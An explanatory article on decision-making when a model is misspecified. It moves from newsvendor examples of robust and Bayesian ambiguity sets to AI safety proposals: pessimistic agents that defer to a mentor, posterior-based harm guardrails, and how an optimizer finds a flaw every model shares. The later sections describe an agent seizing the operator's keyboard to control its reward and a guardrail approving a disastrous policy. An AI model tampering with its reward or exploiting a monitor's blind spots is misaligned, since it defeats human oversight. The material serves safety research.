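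In the Poisson case, a standard model-based confidence interval is computed as if the variance of demand equalled its mean, so it nearly coincides with the credible interval and also covers the true mean about 45% of the time. The maximum-likelihood estimate at its centre converges to the same pseudo-true parameter. Using the sandwich covariance corrects the coverage and gives the wider intervals in the table, but the Poisson distributions with those means still have the wrong shape. After 100 days, the highest probability of demand above 20 in this wider set is about 1.2%, and with more data it falls toward 0.16%.

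The newsvendor who ruled out shares below 0.6 is in a better position than the Poisson vendor, because only her prior was wrong and she can fix it without changing the model family. A 95% confidence interval that allows any value of $q$, computed from her 1,000 days, runs from 0.42 to 0.48 and contains the true 0.45. A uniform prior from 0 to 1 would give almost the same interval. No prior on $\lambda$ would help the Poisson vendor for long, because no Poisson distribution has both the right mean and the right probability of demand above 20.

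## Which methods reach beyond the prior's support?

The Poisson vendor and the firm with the missing cost both need an ambiguity set that contains distributions outside their model families. An analyst can put a ball around each model, place a prior on a much larger family, change how the posterior responds to data, or leave part of the distribution unmodeled. Each method changes which distributions the set can contain, but the limits still depend on the analyst's choices.

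### Balls around the models

Whether a ball adds new outcomes depends on the distance used to define it. The firm's model puts equal probability on costs of 1, 2 and 3. A cost of 1,000 actually occurs with probability 1%, which raises the average cost from 2 to 11.98. The table shows how large each kind of ball must be to contain the true distribution, and the highest average cost over a ball of that size.

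| Distance from the model | Radius that reaches the truth | Highest average, if costs can reach 1,000 | Highest average, if costs can reach 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | none is large enough | at most 3 | at most 3 |
| KL divergence, arguments reversed | 0.0101 | 11.98 | 10,002 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.0128 | at least 11.98 | at least 10,002 |
| Wasserstein distance | 9.98 | 11.98 | 11.98 |

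The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance that Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, use for their ambiguity sets. It relies on a kernel $k(a,b)$, a function that measures how similar two outcomes are. If $\xi,\xi'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $\zeta,\zeta'$ are independent draws from $Q$, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(\xi,\xi')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(\xi,\zeta)] + \mathbb{E}[k(\zeta,\zeta')].$$

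The table uses the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$, which is almost zero for outcomes more than a few units apart. Moving 1% of the probability to 1,000 therefore adds no more to the MMD than moving it to 10. The same is true of the reversed KL divergence. With either ball, the analyst has to state the largest possible cost, and the bound grows in proportion to it.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability moves, so its bound does not depend on that limit. But a ball of radius 9.98 also contains a distribution in which every day costs 11.98. If the firm wanted to limit the chance of a day that costs more than 5, the worst-case chance over this ball would be 100%.

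Among the KL sets, the posterior-expectation version of DRO-BAS allows the narrowest support. As Dellaporta and colleagues note, it contains only distributions whose outcomes are possible under every model in the family. If the newsvendor knows that either every day is busy or every day is quiet, no distribution meets this condition, so the set is empty at any radius. The posterior-predictive version excludes only outcomes that are impossible under all the models.

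The Poisson vendor's true demand is geometric, and a KL ball can contain it because both distributions allow the same outcomes. The divergence of the truth from the closest Poisson model is 3.13. With that radius, she would have to stock 63 units to meet demand on 95% of days in the worst case, about twice the 31 she needs. A Wasserstein ball that contains the truth has a radius of 5.3, and she would have to stock about 124 units because a small share of the probability can move a long way. A KL ball of radius 0.65 leads her to order exactly 31 units without containing the truth, but she could pick that radius only if she already knew the answer.

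### Priors over every distribution

The Dirichlet process, the prior in Diaconis and Freedman's example, can cover distributions on any set of outcomes. It takes a base measure $p_0$, the analyst's guess at the distribution, and a weight $\alpha$, which acts as a number of imaginary observations. After $n$ real observations, the posterior is again a Dirichlet process. As in the Dirichlet model, its mean averages the guess and the observed frequencies with weights in the ratio $\alpha$ to $n$.

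A Dirichlet process prior works well even when its base measure has the wrong shape. If the vendor uses the Poisson distribution with mean 10 as her base measure and sets $\alpha = 10$, then after 100 days she puts the probability of demand above 20 at 12.3% on average, close to the true 13.5%. Her earlier posterior over Poisson models put it at 0.17%. The error from the base measure shrinks like $1/n$, whatever the true distribution is.

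Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the new limit as a posterior support consisting of all distributions that put their probability only on outcomes the base measure allows or the data already contain. If the firm's base measure covers only costs of 1, 2 and 3, the posterior gives a cost of 1,000 no probability until one occurs. The posterior formula then gives it positive probability, although Bayes' rule is strictly undefined in that case.

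Suppose instead that the firm sets $\alpha = 3$ and gives a cost of 1,000 a probability of 10% in its base measure. After 100 days without that cost, its estimated average is 4.9, so it accepts the insurer's offer of 4 a day. But the imaginary observations count for less as real ones accumulate. After 147 days without the large cost, the estimate falls below 4 and the firm cancels the insurance. If the true probability is 1%, this happens about 23% of the time.

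Bariletto and Ho make decisions more cautious with a convex function $\phi$. If $R_p(x)$ is the expected cost of decision $x$ under distribution $p$, they minimize the posterior average of $\phi(R_p(x))$, which penalizes decisions whose expected cost varies a lot between plausible distributions. Their main choice is $\phi(t) = \beta e^{t/\beta} - \beta$, for which, under some technical conditions, the problem is equivalent to

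$$\min_x \max_{\mathfrak p}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p\sim \mathfrak p}[R_p(x)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\mathfrak p\,\|\,\text{posterior})\Big\}.$$

This is close to the ball around the posterior that Shapiro and colleagues considered, with a penalty in place of a fixed radius. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty dominates and the criterion approaches the plain average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the criterion approaches a worst case, which for a continuous cost function is the highest cost at any outcome in the support of the base measure or in the data. With $\beta = 100$, the firm's estimate of 4.9 rises by only about 0.15.

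Their finite-sample bound assumes that costs lie between 0 and a known $K$, and it contains the term $K^2/(2\beta)$. With $K = 1{,}000$, this term falls below 1 only if $\beta$ exceeds 500,000, and at such values the criterion is almost the same as the plain average. Their convergence theorem also lets $\beta$ grow with the sample size.

In their simulations, which included a regression with 100 observations and 90 features, the method performed better on average, and with less variability, than the unregularized method and the same prior without $\phi$. On three real data sets it beat standard regression with and without an L1 penalty, which favours sparse models. None of these comparisons included worst-case optimization over an ambiguity set.

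Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, start from the same weighted average of prior guess and data, but take a worst case over an ambiguity set around the prior guess. This set can include outcomes that the guess leaves out. After $n$ days of data, the worst case has weight $\alpha/(\alpha+n)$, so its effect fades as data accumulate. If $\alpha = 3$, a Wasserstein ball of radius 10 around the firm's guess adds only 0.29 to its estimated average cost after 100 days. They describe an earlier proposal to choose the weight freely, which would let the analyst prevent this fading.

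### Tempered and Gibbs posteriors

A second group of methods keeps the model family but weakens the posterior's dependence on the likelihood. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, called the learning rate, which is usually below 1:

$$p_\eta(\theta\,|\,\text{data}) \;\propto\; f(\text{data}\,|\,\theta)^{\eta}\; p(\theta).$$

For the Poisson vendor, the posterior variance of the mean is then about $10/(\eta N)$. With $\eta = 1/11$ it equals $110/N$, the actual variance of her estimate, so her 95% credible interval covers the true mean 95% of the time. In 2012, Grünwald proposed learning the rate from the data. With several parameters, a single rate generally cannot correct the variance in every direction.

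Tempering makes the posterior concentrate more slowly, but on the same pseudo-true parameter, and a parameter with zero prior probability still has zero posterior probability. The vendor's tempered set is about as wide as the one from the sandwich covariance, and both narrow to a single Poisson distribution.

A Gibbs posterior replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss $\ell(\theta,\xi)$ that the analyst cares about. Chen and Xu (2026), in *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming*, motivate it as the distribution $\nu$ over parameters that minimizes

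$$\int \Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,\xi_i)\Big]\nu(\theta)\,d\theta + \frac{1}{\eta n}D_{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\text{prior}).$$

The solution is proportional to $p(\theta)\,e^{-\eta\sum_i \ell(\theta,\xi_i)}$. The log-likelihood loss with $\eta = 1$ gives back the ordinary posterior.

Changing the loss also changes where the posterior concentrates. Suppose the vendor lets $\theta$ be the stock level and uses the loss $0.95\max(\xi-\theta,0) + 0.05\max(\theta-\xi,0)$, whose average is lowest at the 95% quantile of demand. The Gibbs posterior then concentrates on 31 units without any model of demand, if the prior's support includes 31. Too high a learning rate would still make the posterior overconfident, and 20 days of data would include only about one day with demand above the quantile.

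### Robust Bayesian ambiguity sets

The robust Bayesian ambiguity set (RoBAS) of Dellaporta and colleagues combines a Dirichlet process, a model family and an MMD ball:

1. Start with a Dirichlet process posterior over the true distribution.
2. Draw a distribution $Q$ from it. In practice this means giving random weights to the observations and to some draws from the base measure.
3. Find the parameter whose model is closest to $Q$ in MMD.
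4. Repeat the draws. The parameters found form a posterior over $\theta$, and the average of their models is the centre of the set.
5. Include every distribution within MMD $\epsilon$ of the centre.

The family now determines only the centre, and the ball reaches distributions that no model in the family allows.

In an example with normal data and 20% outliers, the ordinary posterior shifts toward the outliers. The posterior-expectation KL set then needs a radius of 0.42 to contain the true distribution, and at that radius it also contains a distribution whose mean is too high, with an average divergence of only 0.17. A RoBAS set can contain the true distribution and exclude the other, though only narrowly, because the true distribution is at a distance of 0.55 and the other is at 0.65.

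Dellaporta and colleagues tested RoBAS on the newsvendor problem with 20 observations and 100 repetitions. When demand had two peaks and the model only one, Bayesian DRO and both versions of DRO-BAS needed very large radii and led to costly decisions. RoBAS avoided this because its posterior also had two peaks. But an MMD ball around the observed data, with no model or prior, did just as well. With one product, it had a slightly lower mean cost than RoBAS for most radii below 1 and a higher variance. With five products, both its mean cost and variance were lower.

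When 10% or 20% of the training data came from an unrelated distribution and the test data was uncontaminated, RoBAS had better combinations of mean and variance than all the other methods. When the training data was also uncontaminated and the model family was correct, both versions of DRO-BAS beat RoBAS. In a portfolio of five assets and 100 observations, contamination did not affect RoBAS. The method that uses a ball around the data did as well as RoBAS at 10% contamination once the ball's radius reached 0.2.

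Ignoring outliers is right in the contamination tests, where they are errors, but dangerous when they are real. Suppose the cost of 1,000 has occurred once in the firm's 100 days. Ordinary Bayesian updating fails, while the robust posterior still works but barely changes. A single distant observation hardly affects which model is closest in MMD, so only the ball can protect the firm.

The worst case over the ball comes from the problem

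$$\min_{g_0,\,g}\; g_0 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{centre}}[g(\xi)] + \epsilon\,\|g\|_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad G(x,\xi) \le g_0 + g(\xi) \ \text{ for every possible } \xi,$$

where $g$ is a function built from the kernel and $\|g\|_k$ measures its size. Their guarantee requires a bounded kernel, and then every such $g$ is bounded too. If demand has no upper limit, the newsvendor's cost has none either, so no $g$ satisfies the constraint and the worst case is infinite for any positive radius. The solver enforces the constraint at a finite list of demand values only. The largest value on this list therefore sets the boundary, just as the largest possible cost did for the firm.

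The guarantee states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the distance from the true distribution $P^*$ to the centre is at most

$$\inf_\theta \mathrm{MMD}(P_\theta, P^*) + C,$$

where $C$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Working $C$ out from a lemma in their proof, with a kernel bounded by 1, no weight on the base measure and $\delta = 5\%$, gives about 2.1 for 20 observations, 0.97 for 100 and 0.31 for 1,000. Under a Gaussian kernel no two distributions are more than 1.41 apart, so at the sample size of the newsvendor tests the guaranteed ball contains every distribution. The smaller balls that did well in those tests have no such guarantee. RoBAS also takes longer to compute than the other methods.

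### A posterior for some features and an ambiguity set for the rest

Chen and Xu divide the distribution into a part with a posterior and a part without a model. They assume that the outcome, such as a vector of asset returns, has an elliptical distribution:

$$\xi = \mu + r\,\Sigma^{1/2}u.$$

Here $\mu$ is the location, $\Sigma$ is a matrix that describes the shape, $u$ is a random direction and $r \ge 0$ is a random distance, independent of $u$. Normal and Student-t distributions have this form and differ only in the distribution of $r$, which determines how heavy the tails are.

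The distribution of $r$ is unknown, so there is no likelihood. Chen and Xu instead use a Gibbs posterior based on equations that the true parameters satisfy. If $\varphi(\theta,\xi)$ averages to zero at the true parameter, the posterior is proportional to $p(\theta)\exp(-\eta\|\sum_i\varphi(\theta,\xi_i)\|)$. For the location $\mu$, the equation is that the unit vectors pointing from $\mu$ toward the outcomes average to zero. A distant observation counts no more than a near one, so the method works even if the distribution has no finite mean.

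For each draw of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, the method calculates the distances $r_i = \|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\xi_i-\mu)\|$ and puts a ball of distributions around their empirical distribution. It finds the worst expected cost over the ball, then takes the average or the CVaR of these worst-case costs across the draws.

Distributions in the resulting set can put probability on outcomes that never occurred, even when the set is a KL ball that only reweights the observed distances. Since direction and distance are independent, a large gain in the data makes an equally large loss in the opposite direction possible. But no distribution in the set, whatever the radius, makes crashes more extreme than booms.

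The simulations used 20 assets, and the cost was the expected squared shortfall below a target return. The table shows this cost for the version that uses a Wasserstein ball and the posterior average, as a percentage of the lowest cost among the sample average method and two standard DRO methods.

| True distribution | 20 observations, average | 20 observations, worst tenth | 50 observations, average | 50 observations, worst tenth |
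|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.6% | 85.6% | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Laplace | 80.2% | 58.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Slash | 86.6% | 73.1% | 94.2% | 90.2% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 90.8% | 82.3% | 90.1% | 79.7% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 86.5% | 74.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 88.9% | 79.6% | 94.5% | 91.0% |

Each setting had only 30 repetitions, so the worst tenth is an average of three results. The more cautious CVaR version did worse than this one in most settings. All six true distributions are elliptical, so the simulations never tested the assumption that limits the method.

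Chen and Xu also ran a back-test on 30 industry portfolios from January 2020 to August 2026, with transaction costs of 1%. Their four versions earned between 9.5% and 10.5% a year, compared with 7.7% for Wasserstein DRO and 3.4% for the sample average. Actual returns need not be elliptical, so this is a fairer test, but less than seven years is a short record for ranking portfolios. Chen and Xu leave the choice of learning rate open, since their posterior concentrates on the right parameters at any fixed rate.

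### A separate radius for misspecification

Van Oosten and Wang add a KL ball around every distribution in their ambiguity set $\mathfrak M_N$. For an expected cost, the value of a decision is

$$\sup_{P\in\mathfrak M_N}\;\sup_{Q:\,D_{KL}(Q\|P)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[G(x,\xi)].$$

Learning shrinks $\mathfrak M_N$ but leaves $\varepsilon$ unchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is at least the divergence of the true distribution from the closest model, the robust problem's value provably does not fall below the true cost in the limit. This holds for bounded costs and for other continuous summaries of cost, such as CVaR.

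Bayesian DRO has a similar limit. Van Oosten and Wang object that its averaging over models rewards uncertainty about the parameter. In the earlier example where either every day is busy or every day is quiet, Bayesian DRO gave an order of 20 a value of 68.2. If the newsvendor were sure that 68.2% of days are busy, the value at a radius of 0.02 would be 58.7. Taking the worst case over a set of models removes this effect.

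The correction is still a KL ball, so it cannot add the cost of 1,000 to the support. Van Oosten and Wang do not test the correction numerically. Gotoh and colleagues point out that the balls around the posterior and the models can use different distances, so an analyst worried about new outcomes could use a Wasserstein ball only for the models.

### What the data can say about the radius

Any ball around a model is sure to contain the truth only if its radius covers the distance from the model family to the truth. Dellaporta and colleagues say that an analyst who can reasonably approximate this distance can use their guarantee to set the radius. Van Oosten and Wang treat the radius $\varepsilon$ as an expression of the decision-maker's fear of misspecification.

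Data give a usable estimate where they fall. In 100 days the Poisson vendor will typically see 13 or 14 days with demand above 20, enough to tell her roughly how wrong the model is there. For an outcome that has not occurred, no general rule can work. Suppose a rule turns $n$ days of costs into a Wasserstein radius, and the resulting ball around the fitted model contains the truth in 95% of samples, whatever the truth is. Compare two cases:

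- In the first, costs are always 1, 2 or 3.
- In the second, there is also a cost of $M$ with probability $1/(100n)$.

In the second case, about 99% of samples don't contain the extra cost and look exactly like samples from the first. So in at least 94% of samples from the first case, the rule must give a radius large enough to reach the second case's distribution. Because $M$ can be arbitrarily large, no finite radius is large enough for every $M$.

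An MMD ball can contain the true distribution with a finite radius. The frequencies in a sample of 100 observations are typically within 0.1 of the true distribution in MMD. The firm's true distribution is 0.013 from its model, so a ball of radius 0.1 around the model contains the true distribution. But the ball also contains distributions that assign a probability of nearly 8% to a cost of 1,000, so the worst-case average cost is at least 80.

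The firm can put an upper limit on its average daily cost if it knows the largest possible cost. After $n$ days without a large cost, the 95% upper confidence limit for the probability of one on any given day is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. After 100 days this limit is just under 3%, so if a large cost is 1,000, the average daily cost could be as high as about 31. The firm would need about 1,500 days without a large cost before it could refuse insurance at 4 a day with 95% confidence. If costs could reach 1,000,000, it would need about 1.5 million days.

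It may be more useful to ask how large the radius must be to change the decision. Under the firm's model the average cost is 2, so any Wasserstein radius above 2 makes insurance priced at 4 worth buying. A radius of 2 corresponds to an unseen cost of 1,000 about once in 500 days. The firm can ask engineers or other firms whether such a cost is plausible, without estimating a distance from its own data.

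### What predictive checks catch

A posterior predictive check tests whether the model could have produced the data. The analyst draws a parameter from the posterior, simulates a data set the same size as the real one and computes a statistic, such as the number of days with demand above 20. She repeats this many times and compares the results with the statistic for the real data.

For the Poisson vendor, only about one simulated data set in a thousand has three or more such days in 100, while the real data typically have 13 or 14. The newsvendor who excluded shares below 0.6 would simulate about 600 busy days in 1,000, but she observed 450, which is nearly ten standard deviations lower. Either check would reveal the problem long before the ambiguity set had shrunk around the wrong model.

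The result depends on which statistic the vendor compares. If she compares average demand, the Poisson model passes, because the posterior has already matched the average. She has to choose a statistic that matters for her decision and that the model does not fit automatically, such as the frequency of stockouts.

No statistic can help the firm before the cost of 1,000 occurs. A check can detect outliers but cannot determine how an analyst should treat them. The data in Dellaporta and colleagues' example, 20% of which are outliers, would fail a check for normality, but they do not show whether the outliers are recording errors or demand that will return.

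## What does this mean for agents that plan against their own posterior?

Some proposals for safe AI systems apply the same idea to models of the whole world. The system keeps every model that is plausible given the data and judges each action by the model under which it performs worst. Leaving out the true model can do more damage here than in the newsvendor problem, because the system searches through far more options and one bad action may be irreversible.

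### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that learns while it acts. After each action it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world model gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history, so it can describe worlds that never return to the same state. The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of world models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each action it does the following:

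1. Rank the models by posterior probability and keep the most probable ones until their total exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%.
2. For each policy, find the lowest expected discounted reward under any of the kept models.
3. Select the policy for which this figure is highest. The figure is the agent's pessimistic value.
4. Draw a world model and a model of the mentor (a human or a policy known to be safe) from their posteriors, and calculate what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, let the mentor choose the action.

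The models that are kept form a credible region. The second step applies one model to the whole future, unlike the robust Bellman updates for MDPs, so the worst case cannot combine pieces of incompatible models.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the world models and the mentor's policy is among the mentor models. They prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. For any $\beta$, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit. Regret bounds are impossible in general environments, because one wrong action may trap the agent permanently.

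### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened and that a program can recognize from the agent's history and next action, within the computing limits that define the model class. The designers do not have to know what $E$ is. Let $\mu$ be the true world and $w(\mu)$ its prior probability. Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of $\mu$ that is identical until $E$ happens and pays zero reward forever afterwards, and let $c_E = w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. Then

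$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities stays at $c_E$.
2. The posterior probability of the true world can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever falls to $1/k$ of its prior value is at most $1/k$.
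3. The discarded models together hold less than $1-\beta$ of the posterior. If $\mu_E$ holds more than that, it must be among the kept models.
4. Any policy that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

The denominator $c_E\,w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$. If that is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the posterior on the true world is high when the agent takes over.

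Both the theorem and the performance results assume that the true world is among the models. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption innocuous for the class of all semicomputable world models, whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below.

With a suitable prior, the safety result holds even if every model is wrong. Suppose the prior moves a share $c$ of each model's weight to a zero-reward copy of that model. Until $E$ happens, each copy fits the data as well as its original, so the copies together always hold at least a share $c$ of the posterior. If $1-\beta \le c$, at least one copy is always among the kept models, and the agent does not cause $E$. A prior that gives more weight to short programs has this property for any event that a short program can recognize.

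The definition of $E$ then relies on the same assumption. A program can easily detect that the agent opens a particular valve, but detecting that the agent does something that will poison the river may require a model of the river that no program in the class contains.

### A posterior bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the posterior in a guardrail, a separate check that rejects an agent's proposed action if it might be too dangerous. Each theory in a countable class assigns a probability to the data and a probability of harm to each action. The true theory must be in the class and have positive prior probability.

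The simpler of their two bounds assumes that observations are independent draws from one distribution. The true theory $\tau^*$ then eventually becomes the most probable one and stays so. Let $p(\tau)$ be the posterior probability of a theory and $h(\tau)$ the probability of harm under it, and let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the highest product of the two. Then

$$p(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \;\ge\; p(\tau^*)\,h(\tau^*) \;\ge\; p(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tau^*),$$

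so $h(\tilde\tau) \ge h(\tau^*)$. The theorem does not give the amount of data this takes.

An agent's own actions affect its data, so independence rarely holds. The other bound does not assume independence. It uses the argument from step 2, which shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. The guardrail keeps a theory if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones. This total is at most 1, so every theory with a posterior of $\alpha$ or more stays in the set. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the set always contains the true theory. The highest probability of harm in the set is then at least the true probability of harm.

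This bound covers every action at every time, so it holds no matter which agent proposes an action or what that agent knows. A guardrail that averages harm over the posterior lacks this protection, as did the vendor whose supplier knew the true demand distribution.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among 10 actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward depends on which features count. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories about which ones do. If the reward in any round exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode. They ran each guardrail for 10,000 episodes of at most 25 rounds.

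With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ near 0, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the posterior average. A 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below $0.05/1{,}024 \approx 0.00005$, which is at the cautious extreme.

With larger values of $\alpha$, the estimate was too high more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, it was usually too low. Even a guardrail based on the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10% risk per action, since 25 actions at 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

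The simulation drew the true theory from the same prior that the guardrails used, so it never tested a case where the prior excludes the true theory. Bengio and colleagues remark that in this case the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as the Poisson vendor's posterior did. The harm bound then applies to those theories and not to the real world.

### How search finds a shared error

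A stronger optimizer makes an error shared by every model in the ambiguity set more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that one policy in 100 exploits such an error, so that every model gives it the best possible score even though it leads to disaster. An optimizer that draws $n$ policies at random and takes the one with the best worst-case score will pick such a policy whenever it draws one, which happens with probability $1-0.99^n$.

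| Policies compared | Flaw in 1 of 100 policies | Flaw in 1 of 10,000 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

If the flaw were a hundred times rarer, the optimizer could still find it with a search a hundred times larger. A search that moves toward higher scores would usually find it sooner than random draws would.

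Pessimism does not help when every model in the set shares the error, because even the worst-case score of the flawed policy is the best possible score. Adding more models that share the error changes nothing. A larger margin protected the vendor when she chose among 20 sites with independent estimation errors, but no margin is large enough here. Deferring to a mentor also fails, because no mentor can appear to score higher. A guardrail whose theories all share the error would approve the policy.

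A single model in the ambiguity set under which the flawed policy is disastrous would be enough to stop the optimizer from choosing it. In an informal example from Cohen and Hutter, reward is the number an operator types at a keyboard in one world model and the operator's satisfaction in another. Both models fit the data until the agent seizes the keyboard. Seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value if the set contains both models, but it looks like the best available policy if the class contains only the keyboard model. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter.

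Bengio and colleagues make the same point about two theories of harm. In one, the data show harm that has occurred, and in the other, harm that someone has recorded. As long as the recording works, the data cannot distinguish the theories, so a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the ambiguity set.

### Replies to the missing-truth objection

The main dispute is whether any usable class contains the true world. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues consider this implausible for open-ended deployment, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

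Even an ideal class of environments can be too small. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI, the optimal Bayesian agent for all lower semicomputable environments, is not lower semicomputable. A world that contains a second AIXI can therefore fall outside the class the first one considers. Real computers do not cause this problem for the ideal class, but they do for any class that an agent with similar computing power could actually compute.

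*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens the assumption. Each model assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every action, and the environment may pick a different member of the set each round, even in response to the agent's past behaviour. The true distributions then only have to stay inside the sets of one model. For the newsvendor, such a model could be that every day is busy with probability at least 0.6, whatever happened before. It would be true even if the probability changed daily in ways she could not describe, and it would guarantee an average profit of at least 60 from an order of 20.

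Regret here is the shortfall from the best worst-case reward under a true model, and in the cases worked out it grows only like the square root of the number of rounds. But at least one model still has to be true. The method also assumes a known reward function, so it does not address a flaw in how the agent scores outcomes. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

Aryal and colleagues built a first working agent of a related kind. It averages over possibilities that have meaningful probabilities and takes the worst case over the rest. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents, but so far it handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state.

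Another reply separates the quality of the posterior from that of the system that computes it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor to approximate the posterior over statements about the world, without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and they bound the probability that training produces one.

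Their guarantee is relative to the posterior. More computation brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself can be wrong, and they leave open whether the data are sufficient for it to capture the relevant hazards. Wiblin reports, in a summary of an interview with Bengio, that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Such an agent would also search for good actions, so an error in the posterior would matter more.

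*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum post, objects that checking whether the model class contains an adequate theory amounts to solving the safety problem itself. The objection holds for open-ended tasks but is weaker for narrow ones, where engineers may be able to list the relevant hazards without a complete model of the world.

### What a broad class costs

A broader class is more likely to contain the truth, or at least a model that scores a hidden disaster correctly. The first drawback is computation. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple. Finding the set of plausible theories for the harm bound is much harder than approximating the posterior, which is already difficult. Matt MacDermott (2024), a co-author of the harm-bound paper, agreed in a forum post that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part.

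A broad class of theories also makes the system more cautious. When the theories are equally likely, the prior probability of the true one falls as the class grows, so $\alpha$ has to fall too. Going from 10 features to 20 in the bandit test would raise the number of theories to about a million and lower the required $\alpha$ from 0.00005 to 0.00000005. A larger set is more likely to include theories that wrongly predict harm. Bengio and colleagues describe limiting this overcaution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor to demonstrate harmless behaviour.

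Data alone do not remove this kind of caution. A copy of a world model that predicts zero reward after $E$ fits the data as well as the original until $E$ happens, whether $E$ is a disaster or a harmless improvement. To rule out the copy, someone has to cause $E$ and show that rewards continue. A mentor can do this, but only for events the mentor is willing to cause.

How often an agent has to ask its mentor for help depends on how well it can learn the mentor's policy. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an algorithm either queries its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that standard methods can learn, both regret and the query rate can approach zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach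 to agents that maximize unknown rewards, with the aim of avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does.

Cohen and Hutter's agent also eventually stops asking the mentor for help, assuming the mentor's policy is in a known countable class. It can stop because it only aims to match the mentor. With $\beta$ close to 1, it will rarely do anything the mentor has never done, even when doing so would be harmless and earn more reward.
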